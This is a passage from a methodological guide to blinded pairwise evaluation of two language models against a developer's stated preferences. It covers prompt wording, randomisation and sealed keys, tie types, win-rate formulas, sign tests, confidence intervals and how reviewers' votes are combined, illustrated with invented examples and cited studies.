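| Original | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Control rewrites | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Personalised | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 lost almost every time by the beginner's criteria and won almost every time by the advanced developer's. The prompts were the same, so the change of criteria reversed the result. For the beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate rose from 0.03 on the original prompts to 0.77 on the personalised ones. It rose only to 0.06 on the control rewrites, so rewording alone can't explain the increase. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions while GPT-OSS-20B wrote more like a tutor. A prompt that identified the user as a beginner probably led GPT-5.1 to explain more.

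Personalisation made less difference in some other matches. Between two Qwen3 models of different sizes, the win rate for the beginner was 0.54 with both kinds of prompt.

Judge models gave all these verdicts, and the three judges in the GPT-5.1 comparison included both models being compared. GPT-5.1 also wrote personalised prompts, although the trends were mostly similar when another model wrote them. As a check, six graduate students compared completions in 32 pairs. On pairs from the original prompts, they agreed with the judge models 89% of the time, but the researchers had selected shorter pairs on which at least two judge models agreed. Such pairs are probably easier than average, so agreement on other pairs may be lower. Only eight pairs came from personalised prompts. Agreement was lower on those, and the researchers call that part inconclusive.

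Little human evidence therefore supports the figure of 0.77. The experiment still gives the developer a good reason to word the 20 prompts as its own users would, because seemingly incidental wording may affect which model comes out ahead.

### Collecting the completions

Both models should answer under the same conditions. One important setting is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same completion every time. Rakshit and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and the same prompts for all four models they tested. Other conditions include the instructions a developer places before the user's prompt, the length limit, and whether the model can search the web or reason at length before answering. If Model A had to stop at 300 words and Model B at 1,000, the reviewer might mistake a completion that was cut off for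 one that left something out.

Giving two models the same length limit isn't always fair. Itzhak and colleagues allowed the Qwen3 models 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the GPT models 5,000, because the Qwen3 models used more text for reasoning. If the comparison is meant to help choose between products, each product's normal settings may be fairest, since customers will get those. The result then applies to the products as sold, not to the underlying models alone.

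A single completion may be unusually good or bad for the model that wrote it. Yang and colleagues generated 50 texts for each legal task at each level of quality, so that their result wouldn't depend on any one text. Itzhak and colleagues used only one completion per prompt because of the cost, though partial trials with more gave consistent win rates. A temperature of 0 makes a completion repeatable, but it may still be unlike the ones users see at ordinary settings.

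With a larger budget, the developer could draw three completions from each model for every prompt, pair them in the order they arrived, and have the reviewer judge all three pairs. Nobody should pick the best of the three unless users will also be able to choose. The developer learns less about the general difference between the models from three pairs on one prompt than from three pairs on different prompts, so a reviewer with limited time should usually read more prompts rather than more completions per prompt. Repeated completions are most useful when consistency matters, for instance if a model adds moral advice only now and then. The running example has one completion from each model per prompt.

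### Blinding, random order and a sealed key

A reviewer who knows that Model B has had the training will expect it to do better and may unintentionally resolve close cases in its favour. Blinding prevents this by hiding which model wrote which completion. The human evaluation by Rakshit and colleagues is a good example to follow because its question closely resembles the developer's.

The study looked at whether language models' advice matches their stated values. For each scenario, GPT-4o first indicated whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten basic values, such as security and tradition. The advice it then wrote often departed from this profile. The researchers built several versions of a system that compares the advice with the profile and rewrites the advice, and they wanted to know whether people would think the new advice fitted the profile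 better.

The researchers had 360 pairs of rewritten and original advice, from 60 scenarios and six versions of the system. They randomized which text came first in each pair. Each row of the annotators' spreadsheet contained the scenario, the target profile, the two texts without names, and an empty cell for the choice. The question was "Which demonstrates the stated values better?" Annotators could choose a tie but were instructed to do so sparingly. The researchers kept the source of each text in a separate private key, which they used only after the annotators had finished.

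With ties left out, the rewritten advice won 56.7% to 72.4% of the comparisons, depending on the version. The study compared rewritten advice with the original instead of comparing two models. The profile came from GPT-4o itself, so the result doesn't show that the advice fitted anyone else's values. The blinding procedure would work equally well for comparing two models against a developer's preferences.

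For the running example, the reviewer's colleague can prepare the pairs. The colleague numbers them and puts ten slips marked "B first" and ten marked "A first" in a bag. The colleague then draws one slip for each pair to decide the order and records it in a key that the reviewer can't open. The reviewer records "Response 1", "Response 2" or "tie" for each pair and hands over a copy of all 20 decisions before anyone opens the key. The colleague then converts the decisions into wins, losses and ties for Model B. A reviewer working alone can make the draw in a spreadsheet and hide the column that shows the order, which is less secure but much better than nothing.

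Reviewers may tend to favour whichever completion comes first, and the random order spreads that advantage over both models. Judge models can have the same tendency, which is why Itzhak and colleagues had them judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Alternating the order from pair to pair would be a mistake, because a reviewer who recognised the models in one pair would then know the order in all the others.

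### What blinding cannot hide

If a completion contains the name of the model or its maker, the colleague can replace it with a neutral word in both completions and note the change. A recognisable style is harder to hide. After reading a dozen programming answers, a reviewer could probably tell GPT-5.1's short solutions from GPT-OSS-20B's tutorials.

In the running example, the developer trained Model B to begin with the answer, so a direct opening is a clue to which model wrote the completion. The better the training worked, the easier Model B will be to recognise. Editing the openings would remove the clue, but it would also remove the quality the reviewer is supposed to judge.

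The reviewer can therefore check how well the blinding worked by guessing, after recording each verdict, which completion came from Model B. If about half the guesses are right, the reviewer probably couldn't tell the models apart. A higher share is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who recognises neither style but assumes that the trained model fits better will guess correctly on every win. That reviewer will be wrong on every loss, so many correct guesses on losses and ties are stronger evidence that the reviewer recognised the style.

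Another precaution is to use a reviewer who doesn't know that one model is a trained version of the other. Such a reviewer may still recognise two styles but has less reason to favour either.

### One pair judged in full

One of the 20 prompts is "I baked a loaf this morning and it hardly rose. I followed my usual recipe. What went wrong?" Both completions are short and, like the rest of the example, invented.

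**Response 1:** "Your yeast was dead. Old yeast stops producing gas, so buy a fresh packet and your next loaf will rise. Please note that baking results can vary."

**Response 2:** "Probably the yeast was too old, but a cold kitchen could also have slowed it down, and I can't tell which from your message. Stir a teaspoon of the yeast into warm water with a little sugar. If there's no foam after ten minutes, the yeast is the problem. Do eat the loaf anyway, because throwing food away is wrong."

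The reviewer reads both completions in full, then considers the preferences one at a time. For each preference, the reviewer copies out the most relevant passage from each completion before deciding which completion fits better.

| Preference | Response 1 | Response 2 | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: begin with the answer | "Your yeast was dead." | "Probably the yeast was too old" | No difference |
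| P2: say plainly what is uncertain | "baking results can vary" | "I can't tell which from your message" | Response 2 |
| P3: give no unrequested moral advice | None given | "throwing food away is wrong" | Response 1 |

Both completions satisfy P1, which allows an answer to include "probably". On P2, the last sentence of Response 1 earns no credit because it could follow any baking advice. Response 1 also presents one possible cause as a fact, while Response 2 gives two and says that the message isn't enough to tell which is right. On P3, Response 2 tells the user, unasked, that something is morally wrong.

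P2 and P3 therefore favour different completions. Under the criterion, P2 comes first and any difference the reviewer can point to counts, so Response 2 fits better. The reviewer records the decision and the reason: "Response 2 fits better because it says which causes it can't tell apart, while Response 1 treats one as certain. Response 2 moralises about waste, but P2 takes priority over P3."

The colleague opens the key and finds that Response 2 is Model B's, so the verdict is a win. The reviewer keeps the table as well as the verdict. If the developer later decides that P3 matters most, the reviewer can use the table to change the verdict to a loss without rereading the responses. The table also records that Model B broke P3, which a count of wins would not show.

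The reviewer might find the foam test in Response 2 the most useful part of either completion. They can record that in a separate note, but it can't affect the verdict, because none of the preferences is about practical help.

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading written answers in law, proposes a similar record, with a decision and a quoted passage for each criterion. It also points out that a quotation shows where the grader looked, but not that the passage meets the criterion. The reviewer could quote "baking results can vary" under P2 and wrongly give credit for it, but a second reader could at least find the mistake.

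Nagl would also record "not met", "not applicable" and "uncertain" separately. If the user had mentioned forgetting the yeast, P2 might not have applied, and in that case the reviewer should write "not applicable" instead of "no difference". "Uncertain" means that the pair needs a second look or that a line of the criterion needs clarifying.

### Grouping the reasons into themes

After 20 pairs, the reviewer has 20 short explanations in slightly different words. Grouping them shows which faults recur. Itzhak and colleagues did this with the judgements in their 40 public comparisons. They listed recurring qualities themselves, used language models to generate other lists, and compared the two sets. They merged labels that overlapped, such as "Answer Clarity" and "Clear Output", split those that were too broad, and discarded those with little support. They then relabelled every judgement from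 the final list alone, using a label only where the text clearly supported it.

A reviewer can do the same by hand. Some reasons from the running example might develop as follows:

| Reason as written | First label | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Treats one cause of the flat loaf as certain | Overconfident | False certainty |
| Predicts next year's rent without conditions | Unsupported forecast | False certainty |
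| Explains what a deposit is before giving the amount | Background first | Late answer |
| Repeats the question before answering it | Slow start | Late answer |
| Says that throwing food away is wrong | Moral remark | Moral advice |

The second pass is needed because labels change as the list develops. A reviewer who first uses "late answer" at the twelfth pair may have called the same fault something else in the first eleven. One pair can also belong under several themes. The loaf pair counts under "false certainty" for Response 1 and "moral advice" for Response 2, even though only one response won.

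The reviewer should settle the themes before opening the key, because a reviewer who knows the models might call the same fault "false certainty" in Model A and "directness" in Model B. After opening the key, the reviewer can list each theme by model, and the developer may learn that Model B is more open about uncertainty but still moralises at the end of its completions. Reasons that fit no theme should stay in a remainder group, because forcing them into the nearest theme would hide anything the developer had not expected.

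### One overall verdict or a separate judgement on each preference

The reviewer could have read the two completions about the loaf and chosen the better fit. That is faster, and a large study by Yang and colleagues appears to support it, because its lawyers compared texts more successfully than they scored them against rubrics. The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers under instructions that set six qualities, including completeness, precision and nuance, to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate".

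Each lawyer alternated between the two methods and never used both on the same task. When scoring, the lawyer marked one answer at each level against a rubric for that task. When comparing, the lawyer judged the three possible pairs and had to choose a winner for each. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

The researchers then combined the lawyers' judgements for each task. For the rubrics, they averaged the scores at each level. For the comparisons, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level q a strength θ such that

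P(q beats r) = e^θ(q) / (e^θ(q) + e^θ(r))

They ranked the levels by strength and measured how well this ranking matched the intended one. With three levels and no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (Σd²)/4

where d is the difference between a level's intended and recovered rank. A correct order gives 1, one swap between neighbouring levels gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1. Averaged over the 30 tasks, the correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, and a comparison took less than half as long as a rubric score.

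The figure of 0.908 describes many lawyers' judgements combined. Individual comparisons matched the intended order only about two-thirds of the time, but combining them cancelled many of the errors. A single reviewer judging each pair once doesn't have that advantage.

The rubrics did badly partly because most of their items didn't separate the answers. In about three-quarters of the item-by-item comparisons, the better and worse answers got the same score. Where the scores differed, the better answer scored higher only slightly more often than the worse one. In five rubrics that the researchers examined closely, most items did correspond to the six qualities, but mainly to completeness. This is evidence against those rubrics more than against itemised judgement in general.

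Nagl objects that all six qualities rose and fell together in the study. When one answer is better in every respect, a reader can identify it from an overall impression, without weighing the qualities against each other. Real answers often cover different issues, and Nagl argues that rubrics are designed to capture such differences. The lawyers may also have picked up on style. Yang and colleagues found that features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings predicted the lawyers' choices better than chance. They also accept that the advantage of comparison might shrink when texts have mixed strengths.

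They tested this by generating answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs by both methods and chose the answer with the higher average quality in 58% of cases when comparing and 45% when scoring. Comparing's 13-point lead was close to its lead on the original answers, with the difference between the leads within the margin of error. But no people judged the mixed answers, and averaging the six qualities assumes they matter equally.

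The developer's preferences are rarely that simple. Response 2 in the loaf pair is better on P2 and worse on P3, so an overall impression would depend on how much the reviewer minds a moralising sentence. The lawyers could legitimately use their own professional standards, but the reviewer has to apply the developer's. By judging each preference separately, the reviewer can see the conflict and resolve it using the stated order of priority.

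*JudgmentBench* supports comparing completions side by side, and the method used for the loaf does this for each preference instead of scoring each completion alone. There is little direct evidence on combining side-by-side comparison with separate criteria. Nagl notes that researchers have not yet tested comparisons that give a reason for each criterion. In a study that Nagl cites, GPT-5 graded law-school exams about equally well whether it used the professor's rubric to compare answers with each other or to score each answer. There is some support from human readers, since the translators described earlier agreed more when they marked errors in two translations side by side.

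Itemised judgement is prone to the halo effect, in which an overall impression colours the judgement of each item. A reviewer who likes the foam test may become more forgiving of the remark about food waste. Judging P1 on all 20 pairs before moving on to P2 would reduce this, but the reviewer would have to read every pair three times. That may be worth the time for short completions, but copying out the deciding passage is a quicker safeguard for long ones.

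## Counting wins, losses and ties, and what the count supports

Once the colleague has opened the key for all 20 pairs, each of the reviewer's decisions can be counted as a win, loss or tie for Model B. A win means Model B's completion fits the criterion better than Model A's, a loss means it fits worse, and a tie means the reviewer couldn't tell which fits better. In the running example, whose figures are all invented, Model B has 11 wins, 4 losses and 5 ties.

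Depending on what one does with the ties, the same result can look like a narrow lead or a rout.

### Five kinds of tie

A developer would respond differently to a tie depending on how it came about.

| Kind of tie | Invented example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Both fit | Asked whether cooked rice freezes well, both models begin with "Yes" and give different storage tips | None needed |
| Both fail | Asked whether a trip requires a visa, both explain what a visa is before answering | More training on P1 |
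| The texts hardly differ | Two French translations differ by one word | None needed |
| The preferences conflict | One completion does better on P1 and the other on P2, and nobody has ranked the preferences | Rank them |
| The reviewer can't tell | Only one completion warns that a pension rule may be out of date, and the reviewer doesn't know whether that is a real doubt | Ask someone who knows pensions |

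The criterion in the running example ranks the preferences, so a conflict between them ends in a win or a loss. The kinds of tie can overlap, since two nearly identical translations may both fit or both fail, so it is best to record both why the completions tied and whether they satisfied the criterion.

For each tie, the reviewer should record whether both completions fit the preferences or both failed, before seeing the key. Five ties of either kind produce the same tally, but Model B is much better if the completions fit.

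### Whether to allow ties

Thurstone's judges had to choose one of the two specimens, as did the lawyers who compared legal answers for Yang and colleagues. Forcing a choice makes sense because a reviewer often has a slight impression worth recording, and can use "tie" to avoid thinking hard about a difficult pair.

A reviewer who has no impression to record can only guess when forced to choose. If the reviewer guessed on all five tied pairs, Model B would finish with between 11 and 16 wins out of 20, and 13.5 on average. Counting each tie as half a win gives 13.5 directly, without any guessing.

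If no stated preference separates two completions, a reviewer who must pick one will probably fall back on taste or length rather than guess. This is worse than guessing because it could push all five pairs towards the same model. Ties are therefore worth allowing when judging by stated preferences. Rakshit and colleagues allowed them but asked annotators to use them sparingly, which seems a sensible compromise.

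The reviewer can also record a tie and note separately which completion they leaned towards, without counting these notes in the tally. If nearly all the notes favour one model, the reviewer may be responding to something the developer cares about but forgot to write down.

### "Both good", "both bad" and grades of strength

Some studies offer more than one label for a tie. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model compared two attempts at the same maths problem and could call them equally good or equally bad. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad".

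To call both completions bad, a person has to compare them with some standard as well as with each other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, express this as a rule. A voter rejects both responses if

max(q_A, q_B) < r

where q_A and q_B are the quality the voter perceives in each response and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. If r rises, more pairs will count as bad even though neither model has changed.

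This appears to have happened on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. "Both are bad" made up 17.1% of the votes on average, and its share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the wins and losses showed no trend. They found the same rise in "both are bad" votes among repeat voters, whom they identified by network address. They also allowed for the language, difficulty and other recorded features of the prompts, but they didn't have the text of the prompts, so they could have missed some change in what people asked.

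The label is still useful, because a win rate doesn't measure how often both models failed. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare questions that a US Supreme Court justice might ask a lawyer. The questions came from eight simulators and from real court transcripts. A simulator built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest win rate, but five of the other eight sources appeared less often in pairs that annotators marked as bad.

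The developer can make the label more stable by defining it in terms of the criterion. For example, "both completions break P1" is more likely to mean the same thing next year than "both are bad".

Annotators can grade their preferences by strength to record how clear a win was. For *Command A* (2025), the company Cohere's technical report on a language model, annotators could rate either completion "much better" or "slightly better", or choose a tie. The developers then grouped the strong and slight preferences together. Using the full scale did not change the ranking of the models, but it made annotators more confident in their ratings.

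If the reviewer turns grades into points, which model wins can depend on how many points each grade gets. Suppose Model B's 11 wins were all slight and its 4 losses were all large. If a slight win counts as one point for Model B and a large loss as two against it, Model B leads by 11 to 8. If a large loss counts as three, Model B trails by 11 to 12. P1, P2 and P3 don't determine which weighting is right. The reviewer can record the grades to help the developer find the worst completions, but should leave them out of the main count.

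### Why some prompts produce more ties

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three public collections of votes from Chatbot Arena: about 106,000 votes on text-only models, 24,000 on models that search for information, and 30,000 on models that can read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each collection were draws.

Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign that two players are about equally strong, and move their ratings closer together. To test this assumption on language models, the researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far and then updating them. They tried four rating systems on each collection. Predictions usually became slightly more accurate when draws left the ratings unchanged, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Each system's average gain was between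 0.5% and 3% of its original accuracy. Leaving out the same number of votes at random brought no such gain.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the text queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty as on other queries, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of other queries ended in a draw, about 48% of the very easy ones would. The closeness of the two models' ratings hardly predicted draws. Draws were slightly less likely, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the rate, only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps between models.

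Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reports evidence against that last finding. Among pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 wins and losses between them, ties were less common the further the split was from even (correlation −0.575). The median share of ties was 11.4% over all these pairs, but 21.1% for those that split 60 to 40 or closer. Few pairs were that close (6 of the 34 in Lee's main analysis), so the second median is uncertain. The studies may also have counted ties differently. Tang and colleagues use only three outcomes, so their draws probably include votes that both responses were bad.

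The general difference in strength between Model A and Model B is the same on all 20 prompts, so it can't explain why 5 of them ended in ties and 15 didn't, but differences between the prompts might. The developer could therefore change the number of ties by choosing different prompts, and the five ties don't prove that the models are equally good on those requests.

The developer still has reason to keep the ties. If users often ask easy questions, the ties show how often the two models would serve them about equally well. Easy questions also won't always produce ties under the developer's criterion. Chatbot Arena's voters judged by whatever they liked, but the developer is judging on P1, where "What is the capital of Peru?" can produce a clear winner if one model opens with a paragraph about the Andes.

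### Four summaries of the same tally

Let W, L and T be the numbers of wins, losses and ties, and N the number of prompts. For Model B, these are 11, 4, 5 and 20. Four summaries are in common use:

| Summary | Formula | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins over all prompts | W / N | 11/20 = 55% |
| Ties as half a win | (W + T/2) / N | 13.5/20 = 67.5% |
| Decided prompts only | W / (W + L) | 11/15 = 73.3% |
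| Net lead | (W − L) / N | 7/20 = 35 points |

Model A won 20% of the comparisons, but the 55% figure makes Model B look barely ahead because readers tend to assume that Model A won the other 45%. This formula treats every tie as a loss, so a model with 8 wins, 12 ties and no losses would score 40%.

If a tie counts as half a win, as in *Command A*, 50% means an even contest, which makes 67.5% easier to interpret. But ten wins and ten losses give the same 50% as twenty ties, and each model gets half a win even when both completions fail.

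The 73.3% figure describes only the prompts on which the reviewer found a difference. A model with 3 wins, 1 loss and 16 ties would score 75%, slightly more than Model B, even though the reviewer found a difference on only four of the 20 prompts.

The net lead of 35 points could come from 7 wins, 13 ties and no losses, or from 13 wins, 6 losses and 1 tie. A developer who must avoid making any completion worse would much prefer the first result. The net lead also adds nothing to the version with half-wins, because

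(W + T/2) / N = 1/2 + (W − L) / 2N

For Model B, this is 50% plus half of 35 points, or 67.5%.

The choice of formula can change which of two models looks better. If the developer also trained another version that had 12 wins, 7 losses and 1 tie against Model A, it would beat Model B on wins over all prompts, by 60% to 55%. It would trail Model B when ties count as half a win (62.5%), when ties are excluded (63.2%) and on wins minus losses (25 points). Someone who picked the formula after seeing the results could recommend either model.

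Adding easy prompts also affects the formulas differently. If the developer added ten translation requests and all of them tied, wins as a share of all prompts would fall from 55% to 36.7%, and the score that counts ties as half-wins would fall from 67.5% to 61.7%. The net lead would fall to 23.3 points, while wins as a share of decided prompts would stay at 73.3%. Lee found a similar pattern in real votes. Among the closer contests (at the 10th percentile), the distance from an even split was 13.3 points with ties left out, 10.5 with ties as half a win and 9.3 with ties counted against one of the models.

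The reviewer should choose a main summary formula before judging and always print the numbers of wins, losses and ties beside the result, so that readers who prefer another formula can apply it to the same counts.

A developer comparing many models can combine results from different match-ups using the Bradley–Terry model, as Yang and colleagues did for their three levels of quality. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so Rao and Kupper added a threshold below which a judge can't tell two models apart, while Davidson based the chance of a tie on the geometric mean of the models' strengths. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that both extensions fitted Chatbot Arena's ties poorly, with errors above 10%. A developer comparing only two models doesn't need any of these methods.

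### From several votes to one verdict per prompt

If several people judge each pair, the reviewer needs a rule for merging their votes. In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five annotators with training or experience in counselling compare replies to people in distress. They recorded the option that at least three annotators chose. With five votes and three options, the only split without a majority is 2:2:1, which they recorded as a tie.

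This rule is easy to apply, but it ignores some information. It records two wins, two ties and a loss as an overall tie, even though they lean towards a win, just as it does for an even split of two wins, two losses and a tie.

Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues needed a rule for the moot-court study that also worked for two annotators. They kept any label that all the annotators agreed on. If any annotator marked a pair as bad, the final label was bad. If the labels were a tie and a vote for one source, that source won. If annotators voted for opposite sources, the researchers recorded "disagree" and later counted it as a tie.

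Their leading simulator took part in 152 comparisons, with 72 wins, 31 losses, 18 ties, 7 disagreements and 24 bad pairs. Its win rate with ties as half a win was

(72 + 0.5 × (18 + 7)) / 152 = 55.6%

The bad pairs count in the denominator but add nothing to either model's score. The researchers published the disagreements separately, so a reader can recalculate the result without treating them as ties. This is worth copying because two people who see clear but opposite differences give the developer different information from two people who see no difference.

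*DiRAFT* (2026), a study of artificially generated financial transcripts, does not merge the annotators' votes. Two annotators judged each of 100 pairs, and opposite votes counted as one for each side. The study scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then averages the two scores for each pair. Opposite votes average 0.5, so counting them as a tie would not change the overall rate. A win and a tie average 0.75, whereas the moot-court rule counts them as a full win.

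Such details matter most when there are only two reviewers. In one data set that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines, two experts gave different labels to 50.1% of the items, so about half of the "majority" labels would have to come from a convention. Choices of one response outnumbered choices of the other by 1.78 to 1. Two groups of annotators had ranked the models identically. Their rankings still matched when the study resolved disagreements in favour of the more popular response, but not when it favoured the less popular one.

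Another option is to discard unclear pairs. Li and colleagues asked their judge model about each pair eight times and kept the pair only if at least five answers agreed, which left 85.4% of the pairs. That makes sense when choosing clean examples for training, but in a comparison of two models it would remove difficult pairs after the judging and make the difference between the models look clearer than it was.

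The same question arises if each model has written several completions to every prompt. Suppose Model B wins one of three pairs of completions to a prompt and ties the other two. The verdict on that prompt is a tie by majority vote, and a win for Model B if the rule is that more wins than losses make a win. Either rule is reasonable, but the reviewer has to choose one before judging and should also publish the verdict on each pair.

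### Could 11 wins out of 15 be luck?

The running example has one verdict per prompt, so the reviewer can test it directly. Suppose the two models were equally good in the sense that, on any decided prompt, Model B was as likely to lose as to win. The 15 decided prompts would then behave like 15 tosses of a fair coin. A sign test gives the chance that such tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one. The chance of 11 or more wins is

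(1365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 1941 / 32768 ≈ 0.059

The five terms in the bracket are the numbers of ways to get exactly 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 wins. Since 11 or more losses would have been equally surprising, the two-sided result, or p-value, is twice this, about 0.12. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. The usual convention is to require less than 5% before ruling out luck. A p-value of 0.12 doesn't mean there is a 12% chance that the models are equal, since the calculation assumes that they are.

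A single verdict can change the p-value considerably. It would have been 0.035 with 12 wins and 3 losses, and 0.30 with 10 wins and 5 losses. The pair about the loaf of bread was a win only because the reviewer ranked P2 above P3, so reversing that ranking could have moved the p-value from 0.12 to 0.30.

An interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows which win rates are compatible with the result. The Wilson interval for a share p̂ of n decided prompts is

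(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 11/15 and n = 15, it runs from about 48% to 89%. Over many such comparisons, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Model B's true win rate on decided prompts could therefore be just below even, or it could be high enough to leave no doubt about the training.

If the developer had used 200 prompts and found the same proportions, with 110 wins, 40 losses and 50 ties, all four summaries would be the same. But 110 wins out of 150 decided prompts would give a p-value of about one in 100 million and an interval from 66% to 80%. A reader who sees only "73.3%" can't tell which of the two studies produced it.

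Lee gives a formula for planning the number of prompts:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, and n is the number of decided judgements needed for a 90% chance of a p-value below 0.05. If Model B's true win rate is 73.3%, δ is 0.233 and n is about 48. If a quarter of the prompts end in ties, the developer needs about 64 prompts. If the true win rate is 60%, n is 263, and the developer needs about 350 prompts at the same tie rate.

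The running example was therefore too small. With a true win rate of 73.3%, Model B would have only about a 40% chance of winning the 12 out of 15 needed for a p-value below 0.05. A developer who concluded from the p-value of 0.12 that the training had made no difference would be making a common mistake. As Lee argues, an inconclusive comparison often means too few judgements, not that the models are equal. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decided judgements to estimate δ.

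The test and the interval allow only for luck, including which prompts the developer drew. They can't correct for a reviewer who misreads P2 or favours longer completions. That reviewer would make the same mistake on 200 prompts, and the interval would be narrower but still around the wrong value.

### Repeated votes are not new prompts

Asking more people to judge the same 20 pairs adds votes but doesn't test the models on any new prompts. Suppose two colleagues join the reviewer and agree with every verdict. There are now 33 wins and 12 losses, and a sign test on the 45 decided votes gives a p-value of about 0.002. But if the 20 prompts happened to suit Model B, they suited it for all three people, and the extra votes don't correct for that.

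The amount of new information depends on how strongly votes on the same prompt are correlated. If m people vote on a prompt and the correlation between their votes is ρ, the votes are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 1, as in the example, three votes are worth one. At 0.5, they are worth 1.5.

Lee found that this problem had almost no effect in Chatbot Arena's votes. But over 99.9% of the prompts there appeared only once for a given pair of models, so there were hardly any repeated votes to cause it. A developer who has three votes on every prompt can't assume the effect will be as small.

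One solution is to merge the votes into one verdict per prompt and then run the sign test. Another is the bootstrap, which Zou and colleagues used with whole dialogues. For the running example, a program would draw 20 prompts at random from the original 20, allowing repeats and keeping all the votes on each prompt together. It would then recalculate the win rate, repeat both steps thousands of times and report the range containing the middle 95% of those win rates. *DiRAFT* similarly bases its analysis on 100 pairs, not 200 votes.

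Extra reviewers are still useful because they can catch careless verdicts, which makes the 20 verdicts more reliable. But it takes extra prompts to show whether the result holds on other requests. Near-duplicate prompts don't help much, since five questions about boiling eggs are closer to one prompt than to five.

### Breaking the result down by preference

An overall tally can hide how a model does on a single preference. In the running example, P3 affects a verdict only if the two completions tie on P2 and P1. Model B could add moral advice to all 20 completions and still win 11 pairs if it did better on P2 or P1 in those pairs. The reviewer's tables make it easy to count wins, losses and ties on each preference separately.

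The human evaluation by Zou and colleagues shows how much these counts can differ. Annotators compared their model with GPT-4o on several qualities and gave an overall judgement:

| Quality | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 12.5% | 74.0% | 13.5% |
| Identifying emotions and needs | 45.5% | 41.5% | 13.0% |
| Comfort | 45.8% | 38.5% | 15.7% |
| Suggestions | 49.2% | 35.5% | 15.3% |
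| Overall | 48.5% | 35.2% | 16.3% |

The overall result suggests a general advantage, but the model had none in fluency, where annotators usually saw no difference. The percentages are best read as approximate because they don't match the researchers' description of how they were counted. A single verdict on each of 100 dialogues would have given whole numbers.

A breakdown by preference shows the developer what to work on next. If Model B's losses were all on P3, more training against moral advice might remove them. If they were spread over all three preferences, no remedy would be as obvious.

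The separate counts will usually be less certain than the overall count because fewer pairs are decided on each preference. Testing three preferences also makes a chance result more likely. If the models were equal on all three and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 14%. A striking result on one preference is therefore a good reason to collect new prompts that test it, but not yet a firm conclusion.

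### How often, not by how much

A win count measures how often one model's completion fits the preferences better than the other's, but not how much better. Model B's win rate would be 73.3% even if each of its 11 wins came only from placing the answer one sentence earlier.

A count of wins, losses and ties is insensitive to rare but serious failures, as Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) showed in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*. They attached long random strings to 5% of the outputs of six systems that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone. Two measures of the distance between an output and the correct text then placed the damaged versions near the bottom. The ranking from pairwise comparisons hardly changed, because each damaged output could lose only the comparisons in which it appeared. Levtsov and Ustalov recommend filtering out such extreme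 cases or using several measures.

In a set of 20 prompts, 5% is one completion, and a page of nonsense in that completion would add only one loss to Model B's tally. The reviewer should therefore list serious breaches beside the tally and quote the relevant passages. The list should include breaches from pairs that Model B won or tied, since a completion can fit the stated preferences better than the other and still be unfit to send to a user.

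## Why careful reviewers disagree

Suppose a second reviewer judges the same 20 pairs by the same criterion, without knowing which model wrote which completion or seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. The first reviewer gave Model B 11 wins, 4 losses and 5 ties, and the second gives it 9 wins, 5 losses and 6 ties. These figures, like the rest of the example, are invented.

Both reviewers put Model B ahead, with 67.5% and 60% if a tie counts as half a win. The p-value from a sign test is 0.12 for Reviewer 1 and 0.42 for Reviewer 2, so the second set of verdicts is much weaker evidence that Model B fits the preferences better. The totals don't show how often the reviewers differed on the same pair. For that, the developer needs a table that crosses the two sets of verdicts:

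| | Reviewer 2: win | Reviewer 2: loss | Reviewer 2: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: win | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Reviewer 1: loss | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Reviewer 1: tie | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 |

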